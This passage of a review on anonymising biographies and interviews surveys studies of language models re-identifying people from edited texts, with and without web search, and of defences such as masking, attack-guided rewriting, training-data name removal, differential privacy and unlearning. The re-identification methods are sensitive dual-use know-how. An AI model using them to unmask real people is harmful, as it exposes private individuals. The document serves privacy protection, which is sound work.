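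Rates are much lower for real interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Wen and Li searched for all the interviewees and found 43 consistent matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports 53 identifiable interviews in the same collection, or 4.2%. This count may be higher because it also includes cases that narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

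The difference between about 48% and about 4% is due partly to the people and partly to the method. The synthetic interviews have known answers, so every correct name could be counted. For the real interviews, researchers could count only the matches they could support with evidence, and Wen and Li used a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of the work. The 4% is therefore probably closer to the risk for an ordinary professional, but it could be too low if a stronger model is used.

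### Confident answers and wrong names

An intruder can again use the models' confidence ratings to decide which answers to follow up. In Wen and Li's experiment, only 18–45% of the names from six of the search-enabled set-ups were correct. Among the names rated "high" or "very high" confidence, 89–97% were correct.

Without search, Kimi K3's confident answers were still right more than 93% of the time, but it gave them for only 12.3% of the interviews, down from 39.4% with search. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and its accuracy at "very high" confidence fell from 99% to 55%. An archive should therefore check how reliable a model's confidence is both with and without search, and treat the two results separately.

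The name-matching rule probably makes all these figures slightly too high, because it too would accept "Daniel Radcliffe" as a correct answer for "Daniel Craig".

Confident names were less reliable for the real interviews. Wen and Li tried to identify the interviewees directly and got confident names for 72 people. They repeated each search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence. Only 42 of the 72 passed, and some of those may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

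One reason for the difference is that every synthetic interviewee has a web page, while many real people have nothing for the model to find. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for this effect:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Precision is how often the model is right when it gives a name. π is the share of people who can be found. The model names a share *T* of those people correctly and a share *M* wrongly. *F* is how often it gives a name for someone who can't be found. The table uses invented rates of 40% for *T* and 2% for both *M* and *F*.

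| People who can be found | Share of names that are correct |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |

The same model, with the same error rates, is therefore very reliable on a test of well-documented people but mostly wrong on a collection of obscure people.

Lermen and colleagues argue that a cautious attacker can avoid this problem by answering only when very sure. From a test of matching Reddit accounts, they estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart, such an attacker could still match 9% of those that did, with 90% of its answers correct. The evidence for this estimate is weak because they tested only 5,000 accounts without a counterpart. Even with no false matches among them, a false-match rate of 0.06% would still be plausible, and at that rate only about 1.5% of the attacker's answers would be correct.

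Wrong names can harm people too. If the biography described a criminal conviction, a model that named another vet who writes poetry would attach the conviction to an innocent person. In Wen and Li's experiment, models sometimes missed the right person even though the name was in their search results, and in 81.6% of those errors they named someone else. Wen and Li warn that a defence that leads an intruder to the wrong person shifts the harm instead of removing it. An archive should therefore record both the right and wrong names a model gives. If the model names the same living person in most attempts, the text needs editing even if that person is not its subject.

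### Supplying the documents an intruder might have

Web search is hard to study because nobody controls what it returns. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) instead gave a model a fixed collection of documents. They masked the names, dates, places and other entities in 298 Wikipedia biographies kept out of the model's fine-tuning. For each gap, a search program retrieved the most relevant passages from the collection and the model guessed the missing words. The collection had four levels, and the table shows what each would mean for the poet.

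| Level | Documents for Wikipedia biographies | Equivalent for the poet | Gaps filled exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The masked text alone | 6.3% |
| 2 | Wikipedia articles that are not biographies | Pages about the prize and the town | 7.6% |
| 3 | The same, plus other people's biographies | Biographies of other poets and councillors | 9.6% |
| 4 | The same, plus the original text | The unmasked biography | 80.1% |

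At the last level, the model could mostly copy the answers. This level is therefore realistic for an archive whose text has already appeared elsewhere, such as an obituary in a local newspaper. Masking gives little protection if an intruder can find the original.

The first three levels probably underestimate what current models can do, because the model used had only 335 million parameters and made poor use of the documents. At the second level, 53.4% of the missing words appeared in the 100 documents that the first stage of the search had selected, yet the model filled fewer than 8% of the gaps. Some of those words would have appeared in unrelated contexts, since a year such as 1958 occurs in thousands of articles, but a stronger model could probably have used many more of them.

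The first level doesn't fully isolate memory either, because a model can sometimes guess a missing country or year from the surrounding words. Charpentier and Lison also warn that some of the original texts may have been in their models' pretraining data, which would raise the scores.

A model can fill the gaps in a masked text without identifying its subject. Charpentier and Lison tested identification on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, using a second model to rank the 127 possible names. The right name was in the top ten for 28.3% of the masked judgments, compared with 7.9% expected from random ranking. After the first model had filled the gaps, the figure was 32.3% when that model had no documents, 31.5% and 29.1% at the two intermediate levels of document access, and 61.4% when it had the original judgment.

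At the second level, the model had filled 12% of the gaps that hid indirect identifiers, such as places and dates, but fewer than 1% of those that hid direct ones, such as names. The places and dates it recovered didn't help the second model much. An intruder with a stronger reader or more relevant documents might do better, so an archive that uses this method should include the sources most likely to mention its subject. For the poet, these would be the prize announcement, council minutes and the local newspaper.

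### Inference without memory of the person

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested what models can infer about people without having memorised facts about them. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, location, occupation and income. The best model was right 85% of the time. In one example, a user complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

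Inferring that the user lives in Melbourne requires general knowledge about traffic there and none about the user. Melbourne has about 5 million inhabitants, so knowing that someone lives there still provides about 10.6 bits of identifying information, more than knowing their birthday does.

Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found that they had memorised only a few common quotations and web addresses. The researchers worked out the correct answers by reading the comments themselves, and could assign only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible traits. The 85% figure therefore measures only how well the models match careful human readers on traits that such readers can detect.

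*RAT-Bench* rules out memory because the people in it are invented. Its developers took combinations of traits from US census data and had a model write conversations around them. In one set of conversations that only hinted at the traits, GPT-4.1 inferred enough to put 32% of the people above the benchmark's one-in-five risk threshold. After anonymisation tools processed the text, the average was still 28%. The developers chose people who would be easy to single out if all their traits were known, so the rate for a random American would be lower.

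Inference therefore also puts people with no web presence at risk, if the intruder can match the traits against something like a staff list or customer database.

### Linking texts to records at scale

Three studies from 2026 combine inference with search or matching, and show how little web presence an identification may need.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists in Anthropic's collection. A model classified 24 of them as discussing published work, and a model with web search linked 6 of the 24 to specific publications. Some of these were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Web search can find a thesis from one catalogue entry, even though the thesis may have very few readers. Li also notes that the risk grows after the interviews are released, because some of the projects they discuss had not yet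 been published.

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, and a model with web search then correctly identified 67% of the users. About 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than most pseudonymous users.

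They also consider whether the models had memorised the accounts. In related experiments, more reasoning improved the results, which they take as evidence that memory can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is weak, because generating intermediate text also helps models recall memorised facts. A rerun without search, like Wen and Li's, would have been stronger evidence.

Memory of named people plays almost no part in the main test in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-5 two film ratings, with slightly altered dates and scores, and asked it which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix rating histories they came from. Without web access, GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a matching method designed specifically for this data. In other tests, models sometimes identified people while doing an ordinary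 analysis that nobody had described as re-identification. An archive that gives a model both an anonymised text and a file of named records should therefore expect it to connect the two.

### From celebrities to ordinary people

Tests on celebrities overstate the risk from memory for people with little written about them. The West African results show that a model's success can fall quickly when it has memorised less about the subjects, even though they are famous in their own countries. Staufer notes that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which makes it harder to reproduce details unique to one of them. GPT-3.5 couldn't distinguish Osimhen from more famous footballers, so it would have had little chance of identifying a vet who once won a prize from memory alone.

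Tests on celebrities understate risks other than memorisation. Most of them switch off web search, but search matters most for people whom the model has not memorised and who appear on only a web page or two. The tests also use descriptions built from widely known facts, whereas a private person's text may include a thesis topic, a job at a small firm or the exact years of a project, any of which could match a single page. Professors in Wen and Li's sample were much easier to identify than actors, even though actors as a group are probably better known to the public.

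Wrong identifications are also easier to overlook in tests on celebrities. Everyone in these tests is well documented, so a model that names somebody for every text can still score well. On biographies of obscure people, the same model would mostly name the wrong people.

A better test for the poet's biography would use published biographies of other provincial prize winners with a similar web presence. The archive could remove the names, edit the texts in the same way as hers, and give them to the model with search off and then on. Since the archive would know who each person was, it could count how often the model identified them correctly in each setting.

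## Editing a biography so that its subject is no longer recognised

Every edit that hides the subject of a biography also removes something a reader might want, so the archive must first decide what the text is for. Suppose it wants the poet's biography for a collection about people who wrote while working in another profession. The edited text then has to keep her profession and her writing in some form, but it can leave out the ferry and the council. The text's utility is how well it still serves this purpose.

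A rough count of the people who fit the text is a useful check on each edit. The counts below use invented but plausible shares and assume a national archive in a country of 60 million people, so a reader can guess the country but not the town.

### Masking names and other entities

Masking the poet's name takes almost no information away from readers, but it protects her only from people who search for that name. Anyone who looks up the winners of the 2004 prize can still identify her as the only person who fits the biography.

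Masking every named entity also removes Port Ellerby and the years, but the text still describes one person. If the prize has had 50 winners and one person in 2,000 is a vet, the expected number of other winners who were vets is 50 / 2,000, or 0.025.

Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, measured how often this kind of masking fails. They tried to match the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with 728,321 profiles taken from the articles' summary boxes. After they removed all named entities, a search program that compares words found the right profile for 4.3% of the texts, while a neural network trained for the task found it for 79.7%. An archive that checks a masked text only with a keyword search could therefore wrongly judge it safe.

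Placeholders can themselves reveal information about the words they replace. Morris and colleagues point out that if each masked word gets its own placeholder, three placeholders for a hockey team's name narrow it to 11 of the league's 32 teams. Using a single placeholder for the whole name avoids this.

How much usefulness a text loses when its entities are masked depends on who will use it. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced entities with numbered labels and tested five models on the masked text. Scores on school science questions usually fell by less than 5 percentage points, but scores on questions about supplied documents fell by 22 to 47 points. Numbered labels worked better than a uniform "redacted", because a reader can still tell that two sentences concern the same place. However, a label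 such as "Town A" also helps an intruder connect everything the text says about that town.

### Making details less precise

Generalisation protects against readers who match exact values with a list. Applied to every detail of the biography, it might produce this:

> A woman born in the 1950s grew up in a small coastal town, where her father worked at sea. She worked there in a health profession. In the 2000s she won a national prize for her writing. She later served in local government.

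Each statement now fits many people, but few people fit all of them. Suppose the country's literary prizes had 500 winners in that decade, of whom half were women (250), a fifth of those were born in the 1950s (50), a tenth of those came from small coastal towns (5), and a twentieth of those worked in a health profession (0.25). Probably nobody else would match, even without the details about the father and the council.

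Removing the prize, the father and the council makes a much larger difference. Of 30 million women, perhaps one in eight was born in the 1950s. If one in ten of those grew up in a small coastal town, one in 20 of those worked in a health profession and one in three of those stayed in the town, 6,250 women remain. If one in 1,000 of them published poetry, about six fit the description. If the text says only that she wrote poetry, which might be true of one in 50, about 125 fit it.

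| Version of the biography | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Name masked | 1 |
| All named entities masked | 1 |
| Every detail generalised | 1 |
| The same, reworded | 1 |
| Prize, father and council removed | about 6 |
| "Published poetry" changed to "wrote poetry" | about 125 |

The last version reads: "A woman born in the 1950s grew up in a small coastal town and later worked there in a health profession. She also wrote poetry." It has 25 words, down from 58 in the original, and would still be just useful enough for the collection.

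These counts give equal weight to everyone who fits, but a language model is more likely to name well-known people. If the poet is the only one of the six with a Wikipedia page, a model that names anyone will probably name her. For a public figure, the archive should therefore count only people who are about as well known. For someone obscure, what the reader already knows matters more. If the Port Ellerby town archive published the 25-word version, readers would be choosing among 9,000 people instead of 60 million, and the same shares would give an expected 0.2 women who fit.

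### Rewording

Paraphrasing doesn't change the facts about the subject, so the count stays the same, and it did little to hide the subjects of the Wikipedia biographies used by Nyffenegger and colleagues. It does disguise a writer's style, but this helps little if a model knows the writer well. Desai and colleagues had models rewrite 34 stories by authors whom Claude Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. Claude Opus 5.5 had named 32 of the authors from the original stories, and it still named 27.5 on average from the rewritten ones. If the biography quotes the poet's letters or verse, the archive should cut the quotations instead of rewording them.

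A reworded text can look much safer than it is. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested several editing tools on case descriptions from medical examinations. They assumed an intruder who knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and used them to find the edited version. The tools changed the wording more than the meaning. Microsoft's commercial Azure service left 74% of the information in the text.

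A paraphrase can fail to hide a personal fact because of a single phrase. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online post that mentions "uni days", from which a model inferred that the writer had been to university. Two models changed the phrase to "school days" and "academic days", but the inference still worked. A third wrote "weekdays", which removed the clue and left the rest of the post almost untouched.

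### Substituting false details

An archive could instead change the poet's birthplace to another harbour town and the year of her prize to 2003. Nobody would then match every detail, which protects her from a reader who requires a complete match. But a reader who tolerates a few contradictions will still find only one vet who won the national poetry prize. The false year also attaches her life story to the real winner of 2003. The archive should warn honest readers that it has altered some details, but intruders will then know to expect contradictions.

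Wen and Li compared false details with other edits on the 143 synthetic interviews they had used to test masking. Eleven of their twelve model set-ups had web search.

| Edit | Characters changed | Named correctly, average of 12 set-ups | Named correctly, best set-up | Named correctly by GPT-4.1 Mini without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% | 11.2% |
| Named entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% | 5.6% |
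| Risky passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% | 4.2% |
| Entities masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| Risky passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% | 3.5% |
| False values substituted | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% | 5.6% |

Replacing details with false values lowered the average identification rate the most, but an intruder can choose the best model. At least one set-up still named the right person in 99 of the 143 interviews. In some cases, an attribute appeared in several passages and the editing model had missed one. In others, models treated the contradictions as errors in the transcript and kept the name that the remaining details supported.

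Paraphrasing did more to hide the subject's identity here than it had for the Wikipedia biographies, probably because a model with search needs phrases that work as search terms, and a paraphrase can make them less effective.

Wen and Li gave a model the search queries and reasoning from the earlier attacks and had it mark the words that had led to each person. They then trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to mark such risky passages in new interviews. Removing these passages worked far better than masking entities, although part of the gain may come from deleting about six times as much text.

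The experiment provides very little evidence about memory. Its only set-up without search used GPT-4.1 Mini, the weakest model in the group, which named 16 of the 143 people before editing and between five and eight afterwards. The differences within that range, of one to three people, could easily be chance. Wen and Li didn't switch off search for the three models that had named many people from memory, so nobody knows whether the edits that make a search less effective also stop a model from recognising someone it has memorised facts about.

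### Letting an attacking model choose the edits

An editor can't see which details a model relies on, but can prompt the model to list them. In several methods, one model tries to identify the person and lists the details that helped, then another model edits those details, and the cycle repeats. For the poet, the first model would probably start by relying on the 2004 prize. After the year was removed, it would rely on the combination of vet and prize-winning poet.

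Morris and colleagues built an early version that masks single words. At each step, the program masks the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the correct profile, and it stops once that profile is no longer among the *K* best matches. On 1,000 biographies, the method masked 35.9% of the words to bring the share matched correctly below 5%, and 43.5% to bring it to zero. Masking the rarest words first required masking 71.4% and 82.2% of the words to reach the same thresholds. Removing all named entities masked 27.3% of the words but left four in five people identifiable.

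The program also found clues that few editors would notice. In one biography it masked both "American" and the "an" before it, which hinted at the missing word. In another it had already masked "English", but the matching network could still infer the sculptor's nationality from "Cradley Heath, West Midlands".

Morris and colleagues also worried that their matching network might have recalled some of the people instead of matching text with profile, because the pretrained models behind it had seen Wikipedia. They thought this unlikely because biographies are a small part of the training data and the models scored 0% before training on the task. The second reason is weak, because Nyffenegger and colleagues later found that models can contain information about people that appears in their output only after further tuning. If memory did help, the program masked more words than necessary to anonymise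 someone who isn't in Wikipedia. For people who are in Wikipedia, it probably masked too few, because these were small models from before 2023 and current ones have memorised much more.

Editing a biography until one model no longer recognises its subject can also leave the subject recognisable to other models. Morris and colleagues edited texts until one version of their network no longer ranked the right profile first, but another version still ranked it first for 60.5% of those texts.

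#### Attack and rewriting in turn

Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, replaced the matching network with a chatbot. Their method, RUPTA, works in two phases:

1. GPT-4 reads the text and gives its ten best guesses at the name. If the right name is among them, GPT-4 lists the details that gave the person away, and a rewriting model makes those details more general.
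2. Once the name has dropped off the list, another prompt scores how clearly the text still shows the person's occupation. The rewriting model then restores useful details as long as the name stays off the list.

The loop runs for at most five rounds, and privacy always takes priority over utility. Yang and colleagues tested it on DB-bio, a dataset they built from biographies of celebrities. They chose celebrities because existing models had already memorised facts about them, so they did not need to train an attacker on private information. In the final test, GPT-4 was asked to pick the subject from a list of similar people. The researchers measured utility by whether a separate program could classify the person's occupation.

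| Method | Subject picked correctly | Occupation classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 100% | 99.6% |
| Masking by Azure | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| Generalisation in one pass | 73.2% | 93.0% |
| Attack-guided false details | 58.1% | 88.3% |
| Attack-guided rewriting, without a utility check | 52.9% | 92.0% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% |

RUPTA hid people no better than the earlier method in the row above it, but kept more of the information about occupation. Keeping that information is a weak test, however, because a biography could lose nearly everything else and still pass. On anonymised Reddit comments, where the clues to a person's job are subtler, RUPTA reduced correct classification of occupation from 58% to 36%.

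Someone with a list of candidates could still recognise more than half of these celebrities, even after their biographies had been edited to stop the model from guessing their names. Yang and colleagues regard the figures for celebrities as an upper bound on the attacker's success. That is reasonable if the attacker relies only on what the model has memorised, but not if the attacker has web search or a newer model.

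#### Learning the instructions

Running a loop for every text is slow. RUPTA took 76 seconds for an average paragraph, and it sends the original to an outside provider. Loiseau and colleagues instead search for one set of instructions that a model on the archive's own computer can apply to every text. They start with one sentence asking for an anonymised version. The local model edits some sample texts, receives scores for privacy and utility, and proposes better instructions. The program keeps any set of instructions that no other set beats on both scores, so the archive can choose between a more cautious and a more informative one. The search used 222 sample texts for each task.

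Gemma 3 27B did best of the three open models on DB-bio. An attacker with three guesses named 22.4% of the subjects from Gemma's edited biographies, down from 32.4% with the bare starting instruction. The rates for the other two open models fell less, to 34.5% and 38.8%. The rate for RUPTA running on GPT-5 was 26.0%. These rates are lower than the 52.7% in the table at least partly because the attacker had no list of candidates. All of Gemma's edited biographies still revealed the person's occupation.

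The archive would need sample texts whose subjects it knows. Loiseau and colleagues still used a commercial model for some of the scoring, whereas *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to rewrite a text, attack it and judge its quality, so no outside provider sees the original.

#### Defending against search

An attacker with web search is too slow and expensive to run in every round, so AURA, a method by Li and colleagues, runs it only once, at the start. A model with search identifies which details in the text could lead to the person and adds them to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age and location. Another model then rewrites the text until it can no longer infer anything on the list. AURA compares the rewrite with the original to find the risky passages and restores the rest word for word. It then writes several replacements for the risky passages and picks the one that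 reveals least.

They tested it on the 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection in which they had found an identifiable person. They had three models with search try to identify the interviewee from each edited version. To measure utility, they paired facts about the interviewee with points the interviewee made, and counted how many pairs a reader could still recover.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information recovered |
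|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a free masking tool | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed request to rewrite | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One short request to rewrite | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Attack-guided rewriting, without a utility check | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight standard attributes | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA with attributes chosen for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

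The detailed request, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, protected people less than the short one. Asking a chatbot once to anonymise a biography carefully is therefore a poor substitute for a loop. Choosing the attributes separately for each text made the largest difference, probably because a thesis topic or a poem about a particular lighthouse isn't on any standard list of attributes.

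With only 53 interviews, a result of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5.5%. The attackers were also weaker than the best models now available, and the range of 0–7 depends on which attacker was used. GPT-5.4-mini was the most successful.

The bottom row uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to give a mathematical limit on what the output reveals about the original. No other method here offers such a guarantee. The strongest setting left nothing useful. At the weakest, readers could recover 59.3% of the information, and the attackers identified 4 to 10 people. Xin and colleagues saw a similar loss of usefulness when they generated new medical notes under differential privacy. A model answered examination questions less well with those notes than with none.

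An archive can also use only the first half of AURA to mark the passages that could identify the subject, and a human editor can then decide how to rewrite each one.

### Why counting masked details misleads

Developers have usually judged anonymisation tools by recall, the share of marked details that a tool removes. If the poet's biography contains eight such details and a tool removes all except the 2004 prize, its recall is 88%, but the text still identifies her.

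*RAT-Bench* avoids this by calculating how many Americans share the details that an attacker can still infer. Its developers wrote each detail either in standard form or in an unusual one, such as a partly spelled-out phone number. The table gives the share of invented people whose risk remained above the one-in-five threshold.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
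| Azure | 22% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general privacy prompt | 26% | 58% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% |
| Attack-guided rewriting, given the exact attributes to hide | 2% | 18% |
| Attack-guided rewriting, given Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% |

Azure looks best among the ordinary tools partly because it deletes a lot of harmless text. The last two rows use the same method and differ only in whether the method was given the information to look for. A loop that guards against a fixed list of attributes can therefore do worse than simple masking. For a biography, it is better to have the attacker name the person and explain how it identified them, as RUPTA does. Presidio's results also varied by language, with 48% of people left at risk in a smaller English sample, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese.

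Recall also ignores everyone except the main subject. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, introduced SPIA, a benchmark of 675 court judgments and synthetic online posts that mention 1,712 people. For each person, an attacking model infers as many details as it can before and after editing. Two scores summarise the result:

collective protection = 1 − (details still inferable about everyone) / (details originally inferable about everyone)

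individual protection = the average, over people, of 1 − (details still inferable) / (details originally inferable)

Suppose the attacker could infer eight details about the poet and three about her father before editing, and can infer two about her and all three about him afterwards. Collective protection is 1 − 5/11, or 55%. Individual protection is the average of 75% for the poet and 0% for her father, or 37.5%, which better reflects that the editing left him unprotected. This also puts the poet at risk, because a reader who identifies the ferry captain can identify his daughter.

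A masking model removed 99.7% of the direct identifiers from the court judgments, but an attacker could still infer about two-thirds of the personal details (collective protection was 33.0%). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used attack-guided rewriting focused on the person who had brought the case, it protected 47.2% of that person's details but only 36.2% of the details about everyone in the text.

Like recall, SPIA has the weakness of giving a person's sex as much weight as a passport number. A protection score of 33% doesn't mean an intruder could name two-thirds of the people. SPIA is best for finding people who were overlooked in the editing, while a population estimate like *RAT-Bench*'s better shows whether the remaining details single anyone out.

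### When to stop, and when to withhold the text

The archive should fix its limits before it starts, or it will be tempted to stop when the text still reads well. With a 5% limit, it can stop editing once all of these conditions hold:

1. At least 20 people fit the text, counted from what the best-informed likely reader already knows. For a public figure, they should be about equally well known.
2. No model names the subject more often than the guessing baseline in at least 59 attempts each, with search off and then on.
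3. Given a list of similar people that includes the subject, the models pick the right one no more often than chance.
4. At least one of the models played no part in choosing the edits.
5. The text also passes for anyone else in it whom the archive means to protect.

The archive can't recall copies of a published text, so some margin is sensible. On Wen and Li's 143 unedited interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42.0% of the people with search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

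The archive can avoid hours of pointless editing by first writing and testing the shortest version that would still be worth publishing. Adding true details never increases the number of people who fit a biography, so if the shortest version describes too few people, every fuller one will too. The poet's 25-word version fits enough people to go on to the model tests. But if the archive wanted her biography for an exhibition about winners of the national poetry prize, the shortest useful version would have to mention the prize and her other career. At most 50 people could fit the first fact and probably only one fits both, so no useful version for the exhibition would be anonymous.

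The same will be true of most celebrities, because the achievements that make their biographies interesting also identify them. When little has been written about a person, the identifying facts are more often incidental, like the ferry, and the archive can remove them without defeating the purpose of the text.

When no useful version passes, the archive should withhold the text. Withholding loses all of the text's public value, and it fails if the same facts are already in print or if staff describe the contents to enquirers. The archive may recover some of that value by admitting approved researchers to a reading room, or by publishing a finding about the whole collection, such as how many of its writers worked in health professions. It could also ask the poet whether she would mind being named.

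## Removing or blocking the knowledge in the model instead

The archive could leave more of a biography intact if someone changed the model instead. If no model could link the 2004 prize to Ines Harcastle, the archive would have one less reason to leave the prize out. But only the developer, or someone with a copy of the model's parameters, can make that change. They can make it before, during or after training, or when people use the model.

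### Removing copies and names before training

Deduplication deletes repeated passages from the training data, which helps because repetition makes a model more likely to store a fact. If 40 websites carried the same news agency report about the poet's prize, a deduplication program would compare the wording and keep one copy.

The program would also keep her Wikipedia article, its translations and three newspaper profiles, because their wording differs even though they state the same facts. This varied wording also helps a model link the facts to her name. Deduplication should therefore reduce verbatim memorisation and may protect someone known only from one widely copied report, but it does little for a person with a long Wikipedia article.

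A more drastic measure is to remove the names from the training text. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used a program that recognises named entities to replace people, places, organisations, products, events and titles with placeholders. "Ines Harcastle won the prize in 2004" might become "PERSON184 won the prize in 2004". A name keeps its placeholder throughout one document, but PERSON184 may refer to someone else in the next, so the model can't connect facts about one person across documents. Dates, numbers and pronouns stay in the text.

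They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. They also varied how many of the recognised names they replaced. The table gives the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Recognised names replaced | Closed-book questions correct | Common-sense questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 55.6% |
| Half | 20.9% | 55.9% |
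| Three quarters | 9.0% | 58.4% |
| All | 2.9% | 60.8% |

When all the recognised names were replaced, closed-book answers were close to random. But the program missed an estimated 10–13% of mentions, based on a manual check of 50 documents. Cohen and colleagues expect the missed names to be mostly rare and argue that they account for little of the total knowledge. That may be true of the corpus as a whole, but a rare name like "Harcastle" is the sort the program would miss.

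The closed-book result is also less conclusive than it looks. The researchers normally replaced the names in the questions too, so the model was asked "Where was PERSON184 born?", which it couldn't answer even if it had memorised the poet's birthplace. They list the same 2.9% for a version that left the test questions unchanged, but they don't discuss it. In 52.1% of cases, a simple classifier could still tell from the model's internal numbers which entity a text concerned, compared with 78.4% for the ordinary model. The model therefore probably retained some information about named entities.

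The main loss is general knowledge. The model can't name a country's capital or a novel's author unless it is given a document containing the answer. Its language ability held up well. On a standard set of language tasks, another anonymised model averaged 65.8%, slightly above the 64.4% of its ordinary counterpart, though it was worse at telling apart different senses of a word (58.8% against 61.2%). These models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens, so the results may not hold for commercial models.

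A model trained this way could still identify the poet by searching the web. In one test, the anonymised model used a search tool for 56% of the questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and answered more of them correctly. Cohen and colleagues didn't test re-identification, but an intruder with a search tool needs to be good at reading retrieved pages.

Developers can't easily apply the method to models that already exist. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text, its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

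### Limiting the influence of each document during training

Differential privacy can limit what a trained model reveals about its training data, just as it can limit what an edited text reveals about the original. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* the training data, *D*′ the same data with one document removed, and *S* any set of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private if, for every choice of these and also with *D* and *D*′ exchanged,

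Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The developer chooses ε, which sets how much one document may affect the model, and δ, a very small allowance for exceptions. To meet the condition, the training program caps each document's effect on the parameters and adds random noise.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and only one document mentions the poet. If we ignore δ, including that document makes training at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times as likely to produce a model that can name her. For someone who appears in *k* documents, the limit applies once for each, so the maximum factor grows to e^(*k*ε).

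| Documents about the person | Largest possible factor when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

With ε at 1, ten documents about a person are enough to raise the guarantee's bound to a factor of 22,000, which rules out almost nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee then no longer prevents the model from memorising the person, although the model won't necessarily do so. A fact that appears in thousands of documents is also the kind of pattern that training is meant to pick up.

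A developer could instead treat everything about one person as a single record. That would require finding every document about each person, which is hard because many web pages mention dozens of people. It would also require more noise, which makes the model worse. Differential privacy for single documents therefore works best for people with very little written about them, whose details models are least likely to have memorised anyway.

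### Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The developer prepares a forget set, with the material to remove, and a retain set, with material the model should still know. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the usual objective as

total loss = average forget loss + α × average retain loss

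The training program adjusts the parameters to make this total as small as possible, and α sets how much the retain set counts. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary training penalty with its sign reversed. If training had raised the probability of "Ellerby" after "Ines Harcastle was born in Port" to one half, gradient ascent would lower it. The retain set might contain facts about other poets and other harbour towns, so that the model doesn't forget those too. Another method, refusal training, trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions in the forget set.

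#### Deciding what to forget

The model has no separate record of the poet that a developer could simply delete. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU* that one fact may come from many training documents, which are very hard to find, and that the training data of most open models isn't public. Collecting private documents for the forget set could also cause a new leak.

They therefore had the model write about each person from memory and used that text as the forget set. With gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, this removed about as much as using the person's Wikipedia page and did less damage to related knowledge. If the person is obscure, however, the model might invent most of the text and then unlearn the inventions. WikiMem's score could help a developer choose which facts to include in the forget set.

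Removing facts one at a time may also leave enough to identify someone. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, treats everything linked to a person as one target for removal and calls for testing whether what remains could still identify them. If the poet's prize were removed from a model, for example, she might still be identifiable as the vet whose father captained the ferry.

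#### Tests on famous people

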